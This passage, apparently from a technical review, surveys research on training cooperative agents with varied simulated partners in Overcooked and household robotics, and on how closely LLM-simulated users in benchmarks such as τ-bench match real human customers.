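| Maximum-entropy population and human games | Not tested | 91 | Not tested | 93 |

GAMMA raised the average in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was the agent trained on human games in the harder kitchen. One of the seven gains, over the maximum-entropy population in Counter Circuit, was not statistically significant.

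CoMeDi did badly in the harder kitchen because its agents never learned to use tomatoes. An onion cook and a tomato cook can fill a pot with a mixture that neither can fix, and CoMeDi's algorithm disfavours populations that contain both. The population therefore lacked this legitimate difference in style, and GAMMA couldn't restore it because its decoder learns only from the games it is trained on.

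The table also contradicts the results of Strouse and colleagues. Here the agent trained with a model cloned from human games scored at least about twice as high as the FCP agent in both kitchens. Both studies used real participants, but Liang and colleagues gave FCP only eight agents, a quarter of the original number, and had more human games per kitchen. The ranking may depend on how many simulated partners and recorded human games each method gets.

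Adding human games to GAMMA gave the highest average score in both kitchens, though in the harder one its lead over the agent trained on the cloned human model was not significant (p = 0.43). In Counter Circuit, GAMMA with human games scored 91 with people, while the agent trained on the cloned model scored 54. Testing with another cloned model as the partner would have missed this improvement, because GAMMA with human games scored no higher than the other agent in that test.

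### GOAT: an adversary that can only choose

GAMMA draws its partners at random, so the agent may spend much of its training with partners it already handles well. Chaudhary and colleagues added an adversary that chooses the code z. Their method, GOAT (Generative Online Adversarial Training), starts with a GAMMA decoder trained on games from a maximum-entropy population. It freezes the decoder and repeats these steps:

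1. The program draws a random code z, and the adversary turns it into another code, z′.
2. The frozen decoder uses z′ to play the partner.
3. The partner plays one game with a copy of itself and another with the cooperative agent.
4. The program estimates regret as the partner's self-play score minus its cross-play score with the agent.
5. It updates the adversary to raise this regret and the agent to lower it.

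The agent has no effect on the partner's self-play score, so it can lower the regret only by scoring more with that partner.

This regret has the same form as the objective that encouraged handshakes, so GOAT relies on the frozen decoder to prevent them. The adversary can choose among the styles the decoder learned from cooperative games, but it can't change the decoder's weights to add new ones. Chaudhary and colleagues also limit how far z′ can move from the usual codes. The protection depends on the training data and on how the decoder behaves with unusual codes, so there is no mathematical guarantee that every partner will cooperate.

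An invented example shows how regret changes the adversary's choice. Each row gives the average scores with one possible partner, including the highest any agent could reach.

| Partner | Self-play | With the agent | Best possible with this partner | GOAT's regret | Exact regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands in a corner | 0 | 20 | 40 | −20 | 20 |
| Only fetches onions | 0 | 40 | 120 | −40 | 80 |
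| Walks clockwise | 160 | 140 | 160 | 20 | 20 |
| Walks anticlockwise | 160 | 60 | 160 | 100 | 100 |

An adversary that minimises the team's score chooses the partner in the corner, but the agent can learn little from that partner. GOAT's adversary instead chooses the anticlockwise walker, with whom the agent could gain 100 points.

GOAT's regret estimate misses a cook who only fetches onions. Two such cooks never serve a soup, so their self-play score is 0 and the adversary isn't rewarded for choosing them. Yet a beginner might play this way, and an agent that took over the serving could gain 80 points. PAIRED also estimates regret from another trained agent's score, and has a similar weakness when that agent fails.

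To test GOAT's objective, Chaudhary and colleagues trained a version whose adversary minimised the team's score. This adversary mostly kept to one region of codes, and one of the partners it found stood still in a corner. GOAT's own adversary moved from region to region during training, presumably because the agent learned to handle each one. GOAT scored higher than this version in Multi-Strategy Counter, but the test partner was a cloned human model, not a person.

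In the main comparison, forty people each played six rounds with agents trained by GOAT and five other methods, in the same two kitchens that Liang and colleagues had used. In Counter Circuit, GOAT's score did not differ significantly from GAMMA's (p = 0.349). In Multi-Strategy Counter, GOAT's score was 38% higher than GAMMA's, the previous best.

Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that scores in Counter Circuit were already close to the maximum. Liang and colleagues' results cast doubt on this, because adding human games had raised GAMMA's score there from 81 to 91. The GOAT study didn't include that version of GAMMA, so it doesn't show whether an adversary is more useful than a small set of human games.

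Each study also reports at least one p-value below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is implausibly small for 40 or 80 people playing a few short games. The calculations may have treated many measurements from one game as independent. A difference as large as that between 26 and 91 is probably real, but smaller differences are less certain than the p-values suggest.

### Household and assistive robots

*Overcooked* is a small grid with six possible actions. In *Habitat 3.0*, Puig, Undersander and colleagues (2023) studied cooperation in simulated three-dimensional homes, where a robot and a human avatar had to carry two objects to their proper places. They trained one robot with a single avatar that learned alongside it, and another with three avatars controlled by a planning program. Of these three, one moved the first object, one moved the second and one moved both.

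In unfamiliar homes, the single-partner robot completed 98.5% of tasks with the avatar from its training. With a mixed group of ten avatars, about a third of them familiar, it completed only 51%, while the robot trained with three planned partners completed 72%. How much the training partners differed mattered more than their number. Puig and colleagues also trained a robot with eight avatars that learned from different random starting weights, but it completed only 49% of tasks with the mixed group because the eight avatars had learned similar behaviour.

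Thirty people then controlled the avatar with a mouse and keyboard. Each completed ten tasks alone and ten with each of two robots.

| Condition | Average steps per task | Objects moved by the robot | Tasks with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1,253 | None | None |
| With the single-partner robot | 937 | 36% | 12% |
| With the robot trained on three partners | 1,015 | 44% | 13% |

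Both robots made people significantly faster, but the difference between the robots was not significant. Every task succeeded, including those with the single-partner robot, which had often failed with unfamiliar avatars. Puig and colleagues observed that people quickly guessed what the robot was trying to do and changed their plans or moved out of its way. The simulated avatars adapted less, so the simulated test exaggerated the practical value of varied training. The study used real people, but it simulated the robot and the home.

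The itch-scratching robot from He and colleagues, described in the previous section, is an example from personal care. They compared training methods only in simulation, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on varied simulated patients improves a robot's work with real ones.

### Agents that recognise their partner

Varied partners are most useful if the agent can tell them apart and respond differently to each. In *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) trained an agent with a population of 16 partners and focused on the agent's design. They split its policy into a manager and a controller. The manager has a memory of the game and selects one of five or six "skills". The controller chooses actions that suit the current skill until the agent decides to end it.

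Without an extra incentive, the skills tend to become copies of one another. Ahmad and colleagues therefore give the controller a bonus of

KL( π(· | s, z) ‖ π(· | s) ),

where z is the current skill and π(· | s) is the controller's average behaviour over all the skills, weighted by how likely the manager is to choose each. If every skill leads to the same actions, the bonus is zero. The bonus resembles the maximum-entropy method's reward for variety, but it applies to the agent's responses instead of its partners.

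The researchers compared their agent with HiPT, an earlier hierarchical agent, in the five standard *Overcooked* kitchens. They recruited 30 people, 24 of whom completed sessions with both agents.

| Kitchen | HiPT | Ahmad and colleagues' agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 80 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136 | 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 46 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 40 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 20 | 35 |

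These scores imply improvements of 30% to 75%, although the paper's text gives 22% to 47%. Ahmad and colleagues don't report how much the scores varied between people or whether the differences were significant. HiPT was also a fairly weak baseline. In their tests with a cloned human partner, an agent trained by the simpler FCP method scored higher than HiPT in all five kitchens, but they didn't test that agent with people.

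Liang and colleagues tried a more explicit approach, giving the agent an estimate of the partner's code z. This agent learned faster in the harder kitchen, but its score fell when training continued, which they attribute to overfitting to the encoder. They left this version out of their human study.

### What trained partners leave out

Almost all the simulated partners in these studies learned to maximise the game's score. People may have other aims, such as trying the tomatoes or, like some of Carroll and colleagues' participants, finding out where the agent fails. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that FCP may produce poor partners if the reward doesn't match how people approach a task. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) addresses this problem. According to Ahmad and colleagues, it represents human biases as hidden reward functions, so its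 simulated partners can pursue aims other than the team's score. The designer still has to decide which aims to include.

Partly trained agents may also be a poor imitation of human beginners. An untrained network chooses actions almost at random, whereas a beginner may understand the goal but press the wrong key, or stand still while working out what to do. Strouse and colleagues found that people moved surprisingly little during games. The FCP population includes partners that rarely move, but they may not stop for the same reasons as people or start again at the same moments. About half of Liang and colleagues' participants described themselves as novices at *Overcooked*, so beginners are not a marginal case.

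People also learn while they play. In Liang and colleagues' study, team scores rose over successive games as participants gained experience. The frozen partners used in training can react to what happens in a game, but they don't improve from one game to the next. Training with them gives an agent no incentive to help a beginner learn, or to behave consistently so that a person can get used to it. Yet participants praised agents whose actions seemed logical and complained about erratic ones.

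Adding random seeds or rewarding unusual actions doesn't reveal which human strategies are missing. The absence of tomatoes was easy to notice because the kitchen had only two ingredients. In a more open task, researchers may not know what to look for. Recordings of people can expose some gaps, but the participants in these studies were a narrow group too. Liang and colleagues recruited theirs through one website, and 83% were aged 18 to 37. Strouse and colleagues warn that more complex games may need an unrealistically large population of partners to represent all the strategies people use.

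## How far simulated users differ from real ones

Unlike a cook in *Overcooked*, who has six possible actions, a customer in a chat window can type anything, so developers usually have a language model play the customer. They write a prompt describing who the customer is and what they want, and the model produces each message from this prompt and the conversation so far. The model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt leads to a different conversation each time.

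### Customer service in τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) used this method to test customer-service agents on 115 online-shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The prompt also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief.

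1. The user model receives this prompt, which the agent can't see, and writes an opening request.
2. The agent consults the shop's policy, looks up orders with software tools, and replies. The user model receives the replies but not the results of the tools.
3. The two take turns until the user model writes a stop marker.
4. A program checks whether the shop's database matches the one correct final state and whether the agent's replies contain the required information. The agent scores 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise.

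For Mei Davis, the only change should be the return of the bottle, and the agent's replies must include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. An agent that returns the bottle without asking her to confirm breaks the shop's rules but still scores 1.

This scoring needs a single correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues rewrote and reran each prompt until they were certain it left no ambiguity. That makes the scores reliable, but it also removes a difficulty of real customer service, where customers may not have decided what they want.

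The benchmark also measures consistency. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimated chance that it would succeed k times in a row is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent with six successes in eight attempts gets 75% for k = 1, 54% for k = 2 and 21% for k = 4. The attempts differ only in the random wording from the two models, which is a much smaller change than a different customer would bring. A successor, τ²-bench, makes the user's part harder. As *MUA-RL* (2025) describes, it adds 114 telecoms tasks in which the user can also operate tools, as in a call to technical support.

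### People in the simulator's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran all 165 tasks with people playing the customers. They recruited 451 adults in the United States and divided them into three groups, each covering every task once. They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

They compared people and simulators on four dimensions of behaviour, using word lists and text patterns to count features of the customer's messages.

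| Dimension | Examples of what it counts |
|---|---|
| Communication style | Message length, very short messages, polite words, dashes |
| Information pattern | Order numbers and other identifiers per message, length of the first message |
| Clarification | Expressions of doubt or certainty, questions, objections such as "are you sure?" |
| Error reaction | Emotional or accusing words, changes of approach |

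If a feature has the value M for a simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H),

which is 100 when the two are equal. GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages and people did so in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. The average over a dimension's features gives the dimension scores D1 to D4.

The fifth measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), compares the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, took the absolute difference between the two rates at each level, and averaged these differences, weighted by the number of tasks. For the sixth measure, Eval, participants and each language model rated the agent on matters such as efficiency and whether they would use it again. Eval is 100 × (1 − the average difference between the ratings), with every scale running from 0 to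 1.

The User-Sim Index (USI) is the plain average of the six:

USI = [ D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval ] / 6.

The table shows a selection of the results. The first row compares the groups of people with one another.

| Customer | D1 Style | D2 Information | D3 Clarification | D4 Error reaction | 100 × (1 − ECE) | Eval | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
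| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 89.9 | 75.1 | 61.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators, but it was still almost 17 points below the level of agreement between people. Style accounts for 42% of that difference and ratings for another 23%.

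### Polite, complete and patient

Simulated customers wrote more uniformly than people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. The simulated customers also gave too much information at once. In a task about returning an air purifier, a participant identified himself with just "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, in the same role, finished in three turns. It wrote full sentences, volunteered that it had no order number, and put the item, the order and the refund method into a single message.

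The models erred in different directions. GPT-4o expressed doubt in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%. UserLM-8B, a small model trained to imitate users, did so in only 3.0% and used words of certainty ten times as often as people did.

When something went wrong, simulated customers were less likely to push back. In an airline task, a participant whose agent had opened the wrong booking replied curtly that it was the wrong reservation, then said so again later. When the agent pointed out a similar mix-up to GPT-4o, which was playing the customer, GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to the booking anyway. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people. These figures cover all messages, not only those that follow an error, so they are only rough evidence of how customers react to mistakes.

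The language models also gave generous ratings. When GPT-5.1 rated the participants' conversations, it scored the agent higher than they did, by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall performance. It was slightly stricter than the participants about whether the agent had completed the task.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators give the agent an "easy mode". Another likely reason for the difference is that simulators follow the script more exactly. If a participant misreads the instructions and asks for the wrong item, the database ends up in the wrong state and the agent scores 0, even if it did what the customer asked. Participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the program scored as failures. The difference of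 up to 14 points therefore overstates how much easier the simulated customers were to serve.

The participants were also playing assigned customers. None of them had bought the air purifier or would lose money if the refund failed. A real customer might be angrier and more persistent, and would probably know more about their purchases. GPT-5 screened the conversations and removed those in which the participant seemed to play the role badly. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected 15, six of which a researcher had judged acceptable, so the human data may leave out some ordinary behaviour. Simulated users could differ more from customers with real problems than from these participants, but that difference remains unmeasured.

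### What an average can hide

The index compares averages, and a simulator can match an average without resembling any real customer. Suppose half the customers are polite in every message and the other half never are. A simulator that is polite in half the messages of every conversation would get a perfect score for politeness, although no customer behaves that way. An agent that can't cope with curt customers would then look better than it is.

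Simulated users may match the average length of real users' messages without matching how much that length varies. In a study of τ-bench, described below, GPT-4o averaged 13.4 words per message as the customer, close to the human average of about 12.5. Yet Zhou and colleagues found that it almost never wrote the very short messages that people often send.

The formula for D1 to D4 is also very sensitive to rare behaviour, so a small difference in a rare behaviour can lower the score more than a large difference in a more common one. In an experiment on 50 tasks, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of their messages and GPT-5-mini never did, so it scored 0 for that feature. It was polite in 44% of messages, four times the human rate of 11%, and scored 40 for politeness.

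The six parts of the index have equal weight, but a developer may need only one of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a low index, but its ECE is the same as that between groups of people. GPT-5.1 has a much higher index and twice the ECE. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was therefore the better of the two for estimating how often an agent will succeed at tasks of varying difficulty, even though its messages were less like a person's.

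### Why a more capable model need not imitate people better

GPT models with higher scores on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, tended to have a higher USI. The other model families showed no reliable relationship between the two scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a USI of 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro had 61.7. Claude 3 Haiku, at 61.8, was slightly ahead of the larger Claude Opus 4, at 59.2.

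In a summary of *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) suggest that simulated users differ from real ones because developers train most language models to be good assistants, which means being patient, clear and knowledgeable. An unhelpful customer is often none of these. Further training of this kind can raise a model's score as an assistant while making it worse at imitating someone who skims the agent's reply and leaves out the order number.

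A simulator still needs some capability, because it has to keep to its role. In Zhou and colleagues' study, all four models trained specifically for role-play or human-like behaviour scored below the best general-purpose models. UserLM-8B sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. The agent succeeded less often with these four models than with people, which they attribute to poor instruction-following, so a low success rate is not in itself a sign of realism. The newest simulators tested include GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and later models may behave differently.

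### Different simulators and different speakers

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. On the 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This spread of almost 9 percentage points is large enough to reverse the ranking of two competing agents if their developers used different simulators. Some of the spread may be because the benchmark was in the newer models' training data.

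Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person completed four of 18 retail tasks. The researchers chose the tasks by having GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times per task, then picking three tasks at each possible success rate from 0% to 100%. The agent's average success rate was therefore 50% with simulated customers, compared with 45.2% with American participants. The averages were close, but there were larger errors in both directions at particular simulated success rates. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer, and with only 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

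Part of the error on the hardest tasks is statistical. If an agent's true success rate on a task with simulated customers is 20%, it has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. Some tasks in the 0% group were probably there by bad luck, and a second set of simulated runs would also have produced some successes. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging each task's difficulty over all their simulators.

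The error also varied between groups of speakers. The American participants were either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration error in the table is again an ECE, here in percentage points and over six difficulty levels.

| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
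| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference in success between the two American groups remained significant after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI (p < 0.001). Among people over 55, the difference was 19 points, although only 22 of the older participants spoke African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were not significant. Since dialect and race coincided in the American sample, the study can't show that the wording of the messages caused the gap.

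The calibration errors are less certain than the success rates. With about 160 conversations per group, spread over six levels of difficulty, even a perfect simulator would show an error of roughly 5 points by chance. The gap between 11.7 and 20.3, which comes from larger samples, is harder to explain by chance than the small differences between countries.

To find out why tasks failed, the researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of the simulated ones, and the agent alone for 24.5% and 48.9% respectively. A developer who studied only simulated failures would therefore focus on the agent's execution and see fewer of the misunderstandings that arise with people.

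### Rewriting the prompt

The easiest fix is to tell the model how people behave. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and emotional language became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

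Seshadri and colleagues tried two smaller changes. Limiting polite words lowered the calibration error for speakers of African American Vernacular English by 4.9 points but raised it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4 points. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai lowered the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, while the equivalent prompt for Kenya raised the error by 8.6 points.

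### Profiles of real users

*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) based its instructions for simulated users on real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. GPT-4o wrote a profile of how each of 7,275 users writes. Each profile contains up to 15 commands, most with examples from the user's own messages. One command is to repeat words for emphasis, as in "the most the most famous food". Where possible, the profile also includes details such as age and education.

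They tested the profiles by recreating 600 of the conversations. GPT-4o played the user, given either the user's goal alone or both the goal and the profile. Another copy of GPT-4o judged whether each recreated conversation matched the real one on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Match without profile | Match with profile |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and emotion | 7.2% | 39.0% |
| Writing style | 6.2% | 26.2% |
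| Technical knowledge | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| How the user shares information | 7.7% | 36.0% |
| Pacing | 6.5% | 32.0% |
| Average | 24.2% | 45.3% |

Technical knowledge was already close to its maximum, so including it obscures how poor the rest was. Excluding it raises the average from 7% to 33%. Writing style remained the hardest to copy because GPT-4o kept producing tidy text even when prompted to be messy.

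These gains are hard to interpret for two reasons. For 530 of the 600 conversations, the profile drew partly on the conversation that GPT-4o then had to recreate. Zhu and colleagues removed the examples taken from that conversation but kept the commands. They also don't report how often two real conversations by the same person would match, so it is unclear how close 33% is to the best achievable result.

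When six simulators were given the profiles on τ-bench, the agent's average success fell from 48.3% to 45.1% on airline tasks and from 68.4% to 64.9% on retail tasks. Less cooperative customers would be expected to lower success, but these drops are smaller than the variation between runs with different randomly chosen profiles, which averaged 8.0 points on airline tasks and 5.9 on retail tasks. There was no human comparison. Some failures also occurred because a simulator did not follow its instructions. In one, the prompt required the customer to demand a refund five times and then give up without cancelling, but the simulator, using a hesitant person's profile, agreed to cancel at the first offer.

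Zhu and colleagues also found a fault in the original prompts. When told to be "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote only that it was upset. Removing such instructions raised average retail success from 61.4% to 68.4%. A hand-written persona can therefore make a benchmark harder without making it more realistic, and how much harder depends on the model playing it.

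### Good and bad shopping assistants

A simulator that copies recorded users may still react wrongly to a new agent. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, collected data to test this. They paid 897 people to shop for clothes with a chatbot as if buying for themselves, and recorded 4,146 conversations. About a fifth of the tasks used a deliberately bad chatbot, which misread keywords and digressed into trivia. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and reported how they had felt at every turn. They reported frustration more than twice as often with the bad chatbot.

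Meshi and colleagues built three simulators from Google's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt. The second also received the three most similar human conversations at every turn, and the third was fine-tuned on the human conversations. They applied three tests.

The first comparison covered the averages and distributions of measures such as message length and how often users accepted a recommendation. The two simulators with human data came much closer to people than the prompted one, but most of the remaining differences were statistically significant. Separate groups of people were indistinguishable from each other.

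For the second test, they trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a person had written the user's side of a conversation. It gave the simulated conversations an average of 0.004 and was about 99% accurate on held-out conversations. Even a classifier that used only single words and word pairs was 92% accurate. By this test, human data had hardly closed the gap. But a classifier can succeed by detecting flawless grammar, which may not affect how well a shopping assistant performs.

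The third test is the most relevant to a policy that will change during training. The researchers gave two simulators human data from the good chatbot only, then connected them and the prompted simulator to the bad one. The two with human data showed more frustration, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people had, while the prompted simulator stayed polite and patient.

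This is the best evidence so far that a simulated user can react plausibly to an agent outside its data, although it covers only one kind of bad agent. The measure of frustration is also weak. A language model estimated frustration from the text, and its estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with participants' own reports. Human readers did no better, at 0.12. Much of what a user feels may therefore never appear in the conversation.

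## Training assistants against randomised, adversarial and data-based simulated users

To find out which user simulator is best for training, researchers have to train an assistant with each one and have people use the assistants, because comparing simulated users with real ones doesn't show this. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran such a test for open-ended chat in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, although people tried only two of the four assistants trained with simulators.

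### Four simulated users and one training loop

All four simulators run on the same language model, Qwen2.5-14B. Each receives a short summary of what the user wants, which another model wrote from a real conversation in the WildChat collection. The simulators differ in where the user's messages come from.

- **Plain role-play.** A prompt tells the model to act as a human user, to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes. The model writes every message.
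- **Real openings.** The prompt is the same, but the first message is the one the real user sent.
- **Personas.** The conversation starts with a real opening, and the prompt describes a type of user, drawn at random for each conversation.
- **Fine-tuned.** After a real opening, the messages come from a version of the model fine-tuned on the user's side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations. It also learned when users stop.

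The training loop was the same for all four:

1. The program draws 64 real conversations and starts five simulated ones from each.
2. The assistant and the simulated user take turns, with up to five messages each. The assistant sees the conversation but not the summary of what the user wants.
3. Two language models act as judges. They read the summary and the conversation, and score the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The reward r is their average.
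4. The learning algorithm, GRPO, compares each conversation with the others in its group of five. It computes A = (r − m)/s, where m and s are the group's mean and standard deviation, and makes the assistant's replies more probable if A is positive and less probable if it is negative.

Each run took about three days on eight GPUs and produced roughly 100,000 simulated conversations. The main assistant was a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, far smaller than the models behind commercial assistants.

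### Results on WildBench

Suh and colleagues first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations kept out of training. The assistant wrote the next reply in each conversation, and three language models that had not served as judges in training checked it against about 11 requirements. A tie counted as half a win in the win rates.

| Training | Requirements satisfied | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
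|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | |
| Plain role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Single replies to real conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% |

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also beat the persona-trained one head to head, with a win rate of 58.5%. Its advantage over the assistant trained on plain role-play was largest in creative writing, at 13 percentage points, with no significant difference in maths or coding. The four simulators ranked the same when used to train an even smaller assistant, with 1.5 billion parameters.

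The last row of the table challenges the whole approach of training with simulated users. Suh and colleagues trained this assistant to write one reply at a time to real conversations, with the same judges and no simulated user, and it did about as well as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. This method has an advantage on WildBench, which also tests single replies to real conversations. A simulator should be more useful for teaching behaviour whose benefits appear later in the conversation, such as asking a clarifying question, but WildBench can't measure those benefits.

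### What people preferred

In the human study, Suh and colleagues assigned each of 283 online participants a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement to write. Participants picked a topic and exchanged at least five messages with two anonymous assistants, whose replies appeared side by side. They chose the better reply in each pair, and the conversation continued from there.

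| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Fine-tuned simulator against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator against plain role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training an assistant on plain role-play made no detectable difference to people, while training one with the fine-tuned simulator gave a modest but clear improvement. Participants often described the second assistant's replies as more personal and natural, though some found them too long.

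Comparing the fine-tuned simulator with plain role-play tests two changes at once, because only the fine-tuned simulator starts from real openings. On WildBench, real openings alone account for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between the two assistants. The human study left out the assistants trained with real openings alone, with personas, or without a simulator, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fine-tuning or whether people would notice any benefit from personas.

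The choice of task probably helped too, since the assistants differed most on WildBench's creative writing tasks. Both assistants continued from whichever reply the participant had chosen, so each worked with a conversation that the other had partly written. The study measured which replies people preferred, and only indirectly how well either assistant would manage a whole conversation.

### Testing an assistant with unfamiliar simulators

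Most developers can't run a human study for every version of an assistant. A cheaper check is to pair the assistant with simulators that weren't used in its training, much as researchers test *Overcooked* agents with unfamiliar partners. Suh and colleagues paired every assistant with every simulator. They added a second fine-tuned simulator, used only for testing and trained on later WildChat conversations with different assistants. The table gives the judges' average scores, rescaled to 0–100.

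| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Trained on plain role-play | Trained on real openings | Trained on personas | Trained on fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

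Only scores in the same row are comparable, because some simulated users are easier to satisfy than others. The assistant trained on plain role-play nearly matches the one trained on the fine-tuned simulator in the first row, but is almost 10 points behind in the last two. A developer who tested it only with the simulated user it was trained with would have missed this weakness.

When Suh and colleagues tested the assistants with the fine-tuned simulator, the disadvantage of role-play training also grew during the conversation. Both assistants' scores fell in later turns, but the score of the assistant trained by role-play with real openings fell faster. When they tested with the role-playing simulator that had real openings, the gap stayed roughly constant.

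Suh and colleagues propose this kind of test as a practical substitute for a human study. It identified the better of the two trained assistants that people compared, but badly overstated the benefit of plain role-play. Even with the fine-tuned simulators, the assistant trained on plain role-play scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, while people saw no difference. One likely reason is that the scores came from the same judges that supplied the training reward. Changing the simulator can reveal overfitting to the simulated user but not to the judges.

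### Larger simulators

Suh and colleagues then varied the language model behind two of the simulators and trained a new assistant with each. The table gives the percentage of WildBench requirements satisfied.

| Model behind the simulator | Role-play with personas | Fine-tuned on user messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Not tested | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 57.7% | 61.5% |
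| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Not tested | 64.8% |
| Qwen3 (newer), 14 billion | 57.5% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 (newer), 32 billion | 59.2% | Not tested |

Training with a larger fine-tuned user simulator produced a better assistant, though nearly all the gain came between 14 and 32 billion parameters. The assistant trained with the largest simulator had a win rate of 75.0% against the untrained assistant. Larger models also predicted real users' messages more accurately.

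Suh and colleagues report no significant gain from using a stronger model to role-play the user. There may be a small one, since the assistant trained with the larger Qwen3 simulator had a win rate of 53.3% against the one trained with the smaller simulator, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. Even so, a more capable role-player had much less effect than fine-tuning on real messages. This is consistent with the evidence that more capable models don't reliably imitate customers better.

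### Personas as domain randomisation

Drawing a persona for each conversation is a form of domain randomisation that varies the user instead of a physical parameter such as friction. The persona stays fixed within a conversation, so the assistant can infer from early messages what kind of user it has. Suh and colleagues also gave the same persona to all five conversations in a group. Otherwise, a conversation might get a low score because its user was impatient and hard to please, and the algorithm would penalise the assistant's replies for it.

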